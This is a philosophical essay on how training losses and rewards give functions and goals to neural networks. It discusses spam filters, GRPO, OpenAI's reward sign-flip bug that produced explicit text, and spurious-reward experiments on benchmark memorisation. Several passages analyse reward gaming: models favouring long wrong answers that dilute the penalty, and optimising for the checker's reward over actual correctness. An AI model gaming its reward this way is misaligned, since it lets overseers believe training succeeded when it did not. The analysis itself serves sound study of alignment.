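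| Element | Natural selection | Training a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Thing that changes | A population and its traits | The filter and its weights |
| Environment | The organisms' surroundings | The labelled emails and the training code |
| Input | The conditions a new generation faces | An email |
| Output | The effects of the organisms' traits | A probability of spam |
| Feedback | The number of offspring | The slope of the loss |

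Butlin calls a feature stabilized when feedback preserves it because of something it does, and says that its function is to do that thing. For example, when AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was trained to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, some pattern of activity in the network came to accompany pictures of pandas. Gradient descent tended to keep the weights through which this pattern made the answer "panda" more likely. On Butlin's account, the function of those weights is to make that answer more likely when the pattern occurs.

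The spam filter's feedback is the slope of the loss, not the number of mistakes. But a weight that raises the scores of spam emails often lowers both. As with the frog's fly detector, we then can't tell from its history alone whether the weight is for lowering the loss or for reducing mistakes.

The difference appears once a filter classifies every email correctly. Suppose further training raises its margins from 4 to 8. The logistic loss on each email falls from 0.026 to 0.0005. The slope of the loss produced the larger weights, and the error rate, which was already zero, played no part. By Butlin's definition, the larger weights have the function of making the filter more certain, even if the engineer wanted accurate probabilities and considers the extra certainty a defect.

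### Why a function isn't a goal

Butlin thinks that AlexNet, like a heart, has a function but doesn't pursue anything. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency, on which a system acts if it has learned to respond to its surroundings through internal states that indicate what is there. AlexNet meets this condition, so Butlin concludes that the condition is too weak.

He proposes that a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it learns to produce some outputs because of what they make possible later. AlexNet can't learn to do this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture it sees next.

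Reinforcement learning is different. In a common method called Q-learning, a program estimates how much total reward will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and writes this estimate as $Q(s,a)$. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the reward it has just received, $Q(s',a')$ is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number that discounts later rewards.

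Suppose that opening a door in a game earns nothing but leads to a coin worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the program changes each estimate by half the difference the formula gives. On the first attempt, the estimate for the door stays at zero and the estimate for taking the coin rises to 5. On the second attempt, the difference for the door is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program now favours opening the door, although that action earns no points itself.

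Someone could record these moves and train a classifier to reproduce them. The classifier would open the door too, but Butlin denies that it has a goal, because in its training "open" was just the correct label. The consequences of opening the door affected only whoever produced the labels.

A goal in Butlin's sense is a standard that makes some of a system's actions successes and others failures. He says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could therefore have reward as its goal in his sense even if, as Alex Turner argues, it doesn't care about reward.

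Butlin applies the same test to language models. In pretraining, a model's prediction doesn't change which word comes next in the text, so the model acquires functions but no goals. When people later use the model to write long passages, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but it has never learned to exploit this.

Training with GRPO, which rewards correct answers to mathematical problems, probably produces goals by Butlin's criterion. Each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, and training uses the reward for the finished answer to adjust the probabilities of all of them. Butlin counts a similar method, which only records the total reward that follows each action, as enough for agency. The resulting goal would be to earn the checking program's reward, which is itself a stand-in for good reasoning.

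### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Butlin admits that the analogy between learning and natural selection is imperfect. For example, gradient descent changes a single set of parameters instead of choosing among many. This could be a serious problem, because philosophers usually require selection among competing variants to avoid assigning a function to the break in Boorse's gas hose, which also lasts because of its effects.

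Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, discusses the same problem for connections between neurons. He argues that a connection gets a function only if feedback reinforces it *over* some other connection because of what it does. If it were enough for feedback to reinforce a connection because of what it does, almost any self-strengthening process in the brain would create functions.

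His main example of such competition comes from experiments by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the 1960s. They deprived newborn kittens of vision in one eye for several months, and found that the vast majority of cells in the visual cortex then responded only to the other eye. Disuse alone doesn't explain this, because kittens reared in complete darkness kept roughly the normal share of cells that respond to both eyes. Connections from the active eye had displaced those from the deprived eye, perhaps by taking up a substance that both needed to survive.

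Garson calls this neural selection and contrasts it with neural construction, in which frequently used connections grow stronger without others having to weaken. Construction is also more directed, because activity strengthens the connections likely to be useful, so there is less need to produce many at random and eliminate most of them.

Gradient descent looks more like construction. The search that produced Baikal discarded most of its formulas, whereas the spam filter has only one weight for "prize", and the training program calculates which way to move it without trying alternatives. In the training step described earlier, the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.811. If it had started at zero, and so had no effect on any score, it would still have risen, by slightly more. The weight's past effects therefore can't explain why it rose.

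They can help explain why the weight later stays where it is. If some ordinary emails also contain "prize", the upward and downward pushes on the weight cancel at some value. A weight above that value makes ordinary emails look too much like spam, and the slope pushes it back down.

This kind of persistence is enough for Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory Butlin draws on. Shea treats natural selection and learning from feedback as separate ways for a feature's effects to stabilize it and give it a function, as Butlin explains, and doesn't try to show that learning is a form of selection. He includes both because they build complex systems that can reliably bring about outcomes, whereas whatever preserves a leaking hose does not. Gradient descent is a clear case of learning from feedback, so Shea's theory seems to give trained weights functions.

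Garson's approach may do so too. In the latest version of his theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused the trait to reproduce or persist more than others in a population. The members of a population must be of the same type, and must help or hinder one another by using a common resource. He added the resource condition because of a counterexample involving rocks in a tumbler. Hard rocks wear down soft ones and outlast them, but we wouldn't say their hardness has the function of withstanding wear. Since the rocks don't use a common resource, they aren't a population.

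The weights in a spam filter share something like a resource, because the more error one weight corrects, the less remains for the others to correct. Suppose a spam email contains both "prize" and "winner". If the weight on "prize" has already raised the probability of spam to 0.95, a gradient step on cross-entropy raises the weight on "winner" by only 0.05 times the step size. If the filter ignored "prize" and the probability were still 0.5, the increase would be ten times as large.

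In plain gradient descent, the weight on "winner" would stay small. But engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay of 1% per step, a weight that gets no other updates loses 63% of its value in 100 steps, while feedback keeps restoring the weights that reduce the loss. Training with weight decay is much closer to what happened in the kittens.

So whether a training run involves selection in Garson's sense may depend on the weight decay setting. It would be strange for a model's functions to depend on that, which is a reason to prefer Shea's view here. Garson could reply that functions come in degrees, since a collection can be more or less of a population.

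GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers is hard to accommodate on either view. A model's possible answers to a question compete for a fixed total probability, so some can become likelier only if others become less likely. Among wrong answers, long ones persist better because their length dilutes the penalty on each token. By Garson's definition, then, their length seems to have the function of diluting the penalty. Yet these answers persist by weakening the process that would remove them, as the leak in the hose does.

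Garson might accept this result, since he allows a trait to have one function from evolution and a contrary one from learning. For example, the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue things like food and sex, and then acquired the function of pursuing cocaine through learning. But the result is a problem for anyone who wants functions to help us find faults in a model, because it implies that wordy wrong answers are doing what they are supposed to do.

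### The engineer selects too

Even if gradient descent isn't selection, engineers often select among the models it produces. In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko describes a 2014 project by Daniel Yamins and colleagues, who wanted a model that recognizes objects about as well as people do. Training adjusted each network's weights to reduce its error. The researchers then compared various network designs and kept the one that performed best.

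The researchers chose one of several candidates because of what it could do, so this is selection in a much more ordinary sense. Engineers do the same when they repeat a training run and keep the best result, or when they choose among checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of one run.

Engineers can select a model by a different standard from the one used to train it, because comparing finished models doesn't require a gradient. They can count each model's mistakes and choose by the target itself instead of the surrogate loss.

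Suppose two training runs produce filters A and B, and A makes fewer mistakes but has a higher loss. The engineer will keep A if she chooses by number of mistakes, but if she has a program choose by loss, it will keep B.

If she keeps A, then on Garson's theory A has the function of classifying emails correctly, because that is why A survived rather than B. The two filters even compete for a common resource, since only one of them can be used.

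A's training is a less convincing source of functions. Its mean loss is 0.930, barely below the 1 it would be if every score were zero. Its parameters weren't stable either. The slope of the logistic loss has a size of 0.69 on each of A's four cases, compared with 0.72 at a score of zero. Although all of A's answers were right, further training would have pushed its scores up almost as strongly as if they were zero.

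Butlin notes that engineers sometimes train a system only until it performs well enough and then leave it fixed. If the engineer stopped training A because it made no mistakes, then her measurement of the target stabilized A's parameters. In B, by contrast, the surrogate's slopes on the three right answers are only 0.026, so those answers had almost stopped contributing to parameter updates, while the slope on B's mistake is still 0.90.

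An etiological theorist can therefore say that the target gives A a function through the engineer's choice, and that the surrogate gives A's weights functions through training. A performs the first function very well but does little to lower the loss. Garson regards conflicts between functions as an interesting consequence of his theory, not an objection to it.

The engineer's choice explains less about how the filter works, however. Garson holds that natural selection explains why zebras generally have stripes, but suspects that it can't explain why one particular zebra has them, which depends on how that zebra developed. Similarly, the engineer's choice explains why the filter in use makes few mistakes, but not why its weight on "prize" has the value it has. Choosing the best of eight runs conveys at most three bits of information about the target, which is far too little to set a million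 parameters. (Such choices do add up when other teams copy the winning design.)

Elber-Dorozko uses an example to show why the training history matters. A scientist who has never seen a lightbulb notices that it gives off heat and builds a radiator to explain how. The radiator heats just as well, but it reveals nothing about the thin wire inside the glass, which is there to produce light. Similarly, someone who knew only that a spam filter rarely makes mistakes would have no reason to expect it to assign a probability close to 1 to every answer it gives, which is an effect of training on cross-entropy.

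### Could the weights inherit a function?

Millikan's idea of derived functions, which the chameleon illustrated, could connect the weights to the target without treating gradient descent as selection. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, discusses the complaint that, on Millikan's theory, new traits that no selection process has favoured can't have functions. The weights of a newly trained filter are an example, but they may derive the function of classifying well from the training procedure that produced them, which people have copied because it leads to good filters.

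Garson accepts derived functions but objects that it is often unclear which mechanism a function derives from. His example is a brain area that helps people recognize written words. It might derive its function from a mechanism for recognizing shapes, one for communicating, or one for tracking correlations.

The spam filter's weights are for lowering the loss if they derive their function from the update rule, and for classifying emails correctly if they derive it from the whole training procedure. Millikan's idea allows either answer, so we would need a further reason to prefer one.

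### Deployment functions

On intentional theories, a spam filter is for catching spam because people use it for that. This account fits the whole filter, but it is harder to apply to the parts of a neural network, because no engineer chose them individually. *Do Opaque Algorithms Have Functions?* (Hurshman, 2024) argues that such parts have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. The ICE theory has the same difficulty, because it requires a justified belief that the part has a certain capacity.

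*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, answers that intentions about the whole are enough. It defines two kinds of deployment function:

- A system has the deployment function of doing $G$ if people design, deploy or use it to do $G$.
- A component has the deployment function of doing $F$ if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing $F$.

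The paper's analogy is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. According to the paper, forming these structures was therefore a function of the minerals. Similarly, the weights through which AlexNet recognizes pandas can have a function even if nobody ever finds them.

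This resembles Cummins's theory, except that people's intentions determine what the system is supposed to do. On this view, making a model overconfident is a function of cross-entropy only when someone uses the model for a job that overconfidence helps with.

The paper sets three requirements for functions that can explain what a network's internal states represent:

1. A component must be able to malfunction, and not merely play a different causal role.
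2. A component must be able to misrepresent, as when it has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so.
3. The functions must be relevant to what researchers want to explain when they study the inside of a model.

The paper accepts that functions from training meet the first two requirements. It argues that only deployment functions meet the third, because researchers mostly want to know how a model's components help or hinder the tasks people now use it for.

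The test case is a chatbot that learned to predict text but now answers factual questions. Asked how much of the brain people use, it might repeat the popular myth that the figure is 10%. If the myth is common in the training texts, the components that make "10%" the likely answer helped to lower the prediction loss, so judged by their training, they are working properly. On the deployment view, the chatbot is supposed to give a true answer, so it has failed. That verdict on the chatbot seems right, and it doesn't depend on the training loss.

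It is less clear that any *component* malfunctioned. By the paper's definition, a component has a deployment function only if it contributes to giving true answers. A component that only promotes the myth makes no such contribution, so it has no deployment function to fail at. But if a component usually helps by recalling what people write about a subject, and went wrong only on this question, we can say that it malfunctioned. The paper's phrase "characteristic contribution" suggests this reading, but then someone has to decide which range of questions to use in judging what is characteristic.

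The system-level definition is also very permissive. If someone used the chatbot to predict lottery numbers, it would have that deployment function, just as the simple intentional theory gave the constant 7 the function of reducing mistakes because an engineer hoped it would. But the chatbot's components would get no function from this use, because none of them contributes to predicting lottery numbers.

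Functions also change with the user. If a novelist used the same chatbot to write a character who believes popular myths, the components that made the factual answer false would be performing their function. This seems acceptable for a tool with many uses, and Houkes and Vermaas treat aspirin the same way.

The paper's third requirement doesn't favour deployment functions as clearly as the paper suggests. The paper says that researchers want, among other things, to predict how a model will fail. Given the chatbot's deployment function, repeating a myth is a failure, but the function gives researchers no reason to expect it. For that, they need to know that training favoured whatever people tend to write. Elber-Dorozko makes the related point that the history of an ability is evidence about how the brain performs it.

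*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) raises a different doubt about applying etiological theories to language models. Cojocariu argues that these theories of representation became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and flee, and that they lose their explanatory force for systems selected for linguistic adequacy. The chatbot's training, for example, could reward a false sentence about the brain as readily as a true one.

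Chatbots that people use have usually had further training. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, a text predictor that OpenAI trained further, using reinforcement learning, to give responses that people judged to be better. This brings the functions from training closer to the deployment function, since people generally prefer true answers. But the judges can only reward what seems true to them. If they believe the myth about the brain, the further training will also favour "10%", and the chatbot will still fail at the job it was deployed to do.

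## Does a faulty loss still define what training is for?

A chatbot that repeats a popular myth about the brain may have a very low training loss and still fail the people who ask it questions. Whether its training succeeded depends on what the training was for, and that phrase has three readings:

- the purpose people have in running the training,
- the quantity that the procedure actually reduces, and
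- the standard by which people judge the result.

For a spam filter, the purpose is to keep spam out of people's inboxes, the quantity is the average logistic loss on old emails, and the standard is the share of fresh emails that the filter gets wrong. Nobody needs to separate the three as long as lowering the loss also improves the filter. The distinction matters for the hospital's mole classifier if the engineer types a weight of 0.2 instead of 20 for missed melanomas. The doctors want to catch melanomas and consider a missed one twenty times as bad as a false alarm, but the run reduces a loss in which a missed melanoma has only a fifth of the weight of a false alarm.

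### The argument from malfunction

A diseased heart that barely pumps is still for pumping. If its function were whatever it now does, there would be nothing wrong with it. One can argue in the same way about the hospital's loss:

1. The loss is faulty.
2. A thing is faulty only if it fails a standard that it is supposed to meet.
3. The loss as typed can't be that standard, because the run lowered it very well.
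4. So the standard is something else, namely the doctors' twenty-to-one costs, and training is for meeting that.

Baker defends something like the second step. She thinks nobody can understand an artifact's function without also understanding what would count as a malfunction. If a driver presses the brake pedal and the car doesn't slow down, the brakes have malfunctioned, because brakes are for slowing the car.

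The last step needs more support. Calling a loss faulty presupposes a standard but doesn't establish whose standard applies. A spammer could complain that a company's loss is faulty because it produces good spam filters. To dismiss the spammer's standard and keep the doctors', we need a theory of function.

The last step also moves from a claim about the loss to a claim about the whole training run. A technician might train the mole classifier only to check that some new computers work. The loss would be just as faulty, but the run would have served its purpose.

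### The argument from control

Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads three degrees too low. When the owner sets it to 20 °C, it holds the room at 23. If she opens a window, the heating runs until the room is back at 23. Anyone who wants to predict the temperature needs to know that the thermostat holds the room at 23, because the dial setting will mislead them.

The mistyped loss controls the classifier in a similar way. Suppose one in ten moles with a certain appearance is a melanoma, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes the melanomas from the rest. With a weight of 20, the loss is lowest when the classifier gives these moles a score of 0.69, so it flags them. With a weight of 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.02. Gradient descent will move the score towards 0.02 whether it starts at 0.5 or 0.9. If the engineer edits the parameters halfway through to raise the score, further training will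 lower it again.

So the run's goal, in Boorse's technical sense, is the state that minimizes the mistyped loss. On this argument, the loss actually used determines the goal of training.

This is right if "pursues" means no more than that. But concluding that the loss fixes what training is *for* also requires the premise that a system is for whatever it pursues, and the thermostat is a counterexample. Its owner would call a repairer rather than conclude that it is for keeping rooms at 23 when the dial is set to 20.

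A defender of the argument might reply that the reduced quantity is a fact about the machine, while the standard exists only in people's heads. Baker rejects this kind of contrast. She thinks malfunctions, like debts, are real even though they couldn't exist in a world without beliefs and intentions. The laws of physics apply equally to a working space shuttle and to one that is breaking up, so we can't tell from physics alone that the second is malfunctioning. Similarly, the rules of calculus apply equally to a weight of 0.2 and a weight of 20.

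The quantity that training reduces also depends on us somewhat more than the reply implies, because a procedure like AdaBoost fits more than one loss equally well.

### How the two arguments miss each other

The argument from malfunction is about purposes and standards, while the argument from control is about the quantity that training reduces. Both can be right about the hospital. An engineer who wants to predict how the classifier will treat a mole needs the 0.2, and one who wants to know what to repair needs the 20. (Turner's advice to describe what a loss does to a model, and not what it is "aligned" with, suits the first engineer.)

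When people find that the two numbers don't match, which one they change is good evidence of what the training was for. The hospital will correct the file and leave its costs alone. Occasionally people change the standard instead, and the product stops counting as a failure, as happened when Silver's weak adhesive turned out to be useful for notes.

People can still disagree about whether the run did what the team intended, because the team intended both to lower the loss in that file and to train on a loss with a weight of 20. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake likewise means to take that umbrella and means to take her own. We would normally say that she was trying to take her own, because she acts on that intention when she discovers the mistake. By this test, the hospital's run failed.

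### A reward with the wrong sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a real run in which the three readings came apart dramatically. The team, at OpenAI, was training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to give any continuation a rating $r$. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to raise

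$$r - \beta \log\frac{\pi}{\rho},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation and $\rho$ is the probability that the original model gave to it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from ordinary prose, and $\beta$ sets its strength. Raising this reward is the same as lowering a loss equal to minus the reward.

While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Their account is brief. It makes sense if the penalty's sign flipped twice, once by itself and once as part of the whole reward, so that the two flips cancelled and only the rating ended up reversed. Some invented figures show the difference:

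| Continuation | Rating | Penalty | Intended reward | Whole reward reversed | Only the rating reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Sexually explicit | −2.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 6.0 | −6.0 | 6.0 | −6.0 |

Because only the rating was reversed, the best continuation was fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible, which Ziegler and colleagues call "not gibberish but maximally bad output". If the whole reward had changed sign, gibberish would have scored best. Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

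The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let a labeller end the run. Their suggestion implies that labellers were seeing the output during training. If the program was also learning from their new ratings, every honest low rating gave it more precise information about what to produce.

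This case supports the argument from control, because someone who knew about the reversed rating could have predicted the output, while someone who knew only that the team wanted happy text could not. It supports the argument from malfunction at least as strongly, since nobody concluded that the run was for writing pornography.

On the simple intentional theory, the reward was for making the model write happily, so the reward failed. It also malfunctioned by Baker's definition, because competent people used it as its designers intended and success was possible. Labellers preferred a correctly trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Under the ICE theory with De Ridder's amendment, the team could still say, after finding the bug, that the code ought to have made the model write happily.

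An etiological theorist would treat the flipped sign as a copying error. Ziegler and colleagues took their method from earlier work that trained systems on human comparisons. If people kept using the method because it produced behaviour they liked, then producing such behaviour was also the function of this copy, which failed to perform it. Artiga's theory supports the same conclusion more strongly, since the team also intended the code to produce happy text, and nobody had intended the effect it had that night or copied the code because of that effect.

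The system theory implies otherwise. If we are explaining how the run produced fluent, explicit text, the reversed rating had the function of steering the model towards that text, and it performed this function well. The penalty is awkward for any theory because it worked as intended, and the output was so bad because the penalty kept it coherent.

### Rewards from a coin toss

With the reversed rating, training gave the opposite of what the team wanted because the signal contained a lot of information about what people liked. Conversely, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that results improved even though the signal contained no information about what the researchers wanted.

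Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO, the method whose bias towards long wrong answers came up earlier. They replaced the usual reward for right answers with progressively worse rewards and tested the model on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before training, the model had solved 49.4% of them.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
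|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting anything in the answer box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers may have carried some information, because many were close to the right ones, whereas a coin toss carries none. GRPO rewards the answers that win the toss and penalizes those that lose it. If most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalized ones, so rewarding mostly right answers doesn't explain why the coin tosses helped.

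Eight other models gained much less from the bad rewards. The general-purpose Qwen models benefited from most of them, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models nearly always stayed the same or got worse. For OLMo, only correct rewards produced a large improvement.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to write Python code. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Simply making the model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered one Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

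Two controls suggest what caused the improvement. In the first, the reward was always zero and nothing changed, just as the engineer's constant 7 never changes a parameter. Coin-toss rewards, by contrast, eventually helped at every probability of heads tested, from 0.1% to 70%. The second control removed clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Without it, coin tosses gave no dependable improvement, though scores in individual runs sometimes rose or fell by chance.

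Clipping can favour what a model already tends to write. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below a token's old probability. Within them, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Outside them, clipping removes any push further from the old value, so only pushes back towards it count. A token with an old probability of 0.5 can cross its upper limit of 0.6 and get pushed down again. But a token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never gets this correction.

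### Did the model get better at mathematics?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these partial problems. On a newer set of problems, it completed none word for word and correctly answered 2%.

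They then generated fresh arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, while coin-toss rewards did not reliably help. Reversed rewards, the arithmetic counterpart of OpenAI's bug, made its performance collapse. They conclude that training on random rewards mostly helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards* also contains slight evidence of this. On a 2025 competition held after all the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

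The starting score is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several such papers with official or standardized results, and Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short summary of the debate, gives Qwen's corrected baseline as 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With that baseline, coin-toss rewards would add about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons can be slightly unfair when the prompts differ, but they think reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

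Later work has not settled the mechanism. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying layers that seem to switch the network from reasoning to recall. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, so they doubt that leaked tests explain everything. They also argue that clipping makes a model more confident but can't by itself make it more accurate. On their account, a strong model benefits because few of its answers are wrong, so chance rewards do little damage. They cite Oertell and colleagues, who found that random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes a decline.

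Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested two versions of OLMo, saved shortly before and shortly after its training data shifted towards higher-quality and task-focused text. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and the test problems were synthetic. When the answers came from the earlier version, that version gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. So neither leaked problems nor the quality of the answers can fully explain the gains, and the model's starting state also matters.

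Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their summary to say that such gains on Qwen models may not reflect improved ability. That seems right for MATH-500, though Mao and colleagues' results make it hard to attribute every gain from random rewards to memorized answers.

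### What the coin tosses do to the two arguments

The argument from control fits this case badly. A fair-coin reward averages one half for every possible model, so there is no better model for training to move toward. A defender can reply that the loss as run includes clipping, and that training moved the model toward outputs it already gave high probability. But the same loss improved Qwen and did not improve OLMo. A thermostat brings a cold room and a warm one to the same temperature, whereas here the result depended heavily on the starting model. So the loss as run does not always determine the result of training, let alone what training is for.

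The argument from malfunction has a different difficulty, because the standard was faulty too. A score on MATH-500 is supposed to show how well a model solves problems, but it can't show this for a model that remembers the answers. To call the test faulty, we again have to appeal to a purpose beyond it, in this case producing a model that can solve new problems. In practice, this regress ends when people have no further aim that the test is meant to serve. If a company only wanted a higher number to advertise, leaked problems wouldn't be a fault from its point of view.

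So when the standard and the purpose conflict, the argument from malfunction supports the purpose. Like a loss, a benchmark defines what training is for only through what people want from it.

### Does success by accident count?

Shao and colleagues chose the coin tosses deliberately to see how little guidance training needs, so nothing malfunctioned in their experiment. To test the theories, suppose instead that a team means to reward right answers, but a bug makes its checking program return coin tosses, and the model still gets better at mathematics. Did the checking program perform its function?

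The answer depends partly on what "by accident" means. In Mao and colleagues' experiment with answers from the earlier version of OLMo, the later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run was a fluke, since the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5 points and the other fifteen therefore averaged only about a third of a point. But Qwen's gains appeared with every coin except the one that never came up heads, so they were accidental only in the sense that nobody designed the reward to produce them.

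On the simple intentional theory, the buggy program failed to do what the team wanted, which was to tell right answers from wrong ones. The run still achieved the team's purpose. Similarly, a stopped clock that happens to show the right time is still broken, even though its owner learns the time. The program also malfunctioned under Artiga's looser account, because it didn't help the model in the way it was supposed to.

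Before the team found the bug, they may well have met the ICE theory's conditions for saying that the program was for recognizing right answers, although their belief that it could was false. Someone who has read *Spurious Rewards* could now justifiably plan to use coin tosses to raise a Qwen model's score on MATH-500, and relative to that plan, raising the score would be a function of the coin tosses.

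An etiological theorist has to decide how to describe the function, as with the frog. People copied checking programs because rewarding right answers made models better. If the function is just to make models better, the buggy program performed it. If the function is to make them better by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, the program failed and the improvement was luck. The narrower description seems preferable because it explains why engineers would fix the program even after a good run, since their next model might be more like OLMo than Qwen.

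Choosing among runs complicates this. If the team trains 16 models with rewards set by coin tosses and keeps the most accurate, the tosses supply random variation and the team's test selects from it. On Garson's theory, accuracy is then one of the chosen model's functions, but only the test, not the reward, distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The system theory treats accidental success like any other kind. The coin tosses contributed to the improvement, because a reward that is always zero changes nothing. Their function, relative to an explanation of the improvement, was therefore to disturb the model. Under Artiga's stricter theory, producing the improvement was not yet a function when the improvement first appeared, because nobody had intended it or copied the reward because of it.

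A faulty reward can gain a purpose once people know about its effects. Mao and colleagues propose using random rewards to measure how much ability further training could bring out in a model. Two of their OLMo versions each solved 3.5% of a set of problems, but after training with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. Models with the same score can therefore differ greatly in what they are ready to learn. Random rewards are useful for investigating this readiness because they can't teach the model which answers are right. A checking program that returns random rewards is broken, but it does what the researchers need for this measurement.
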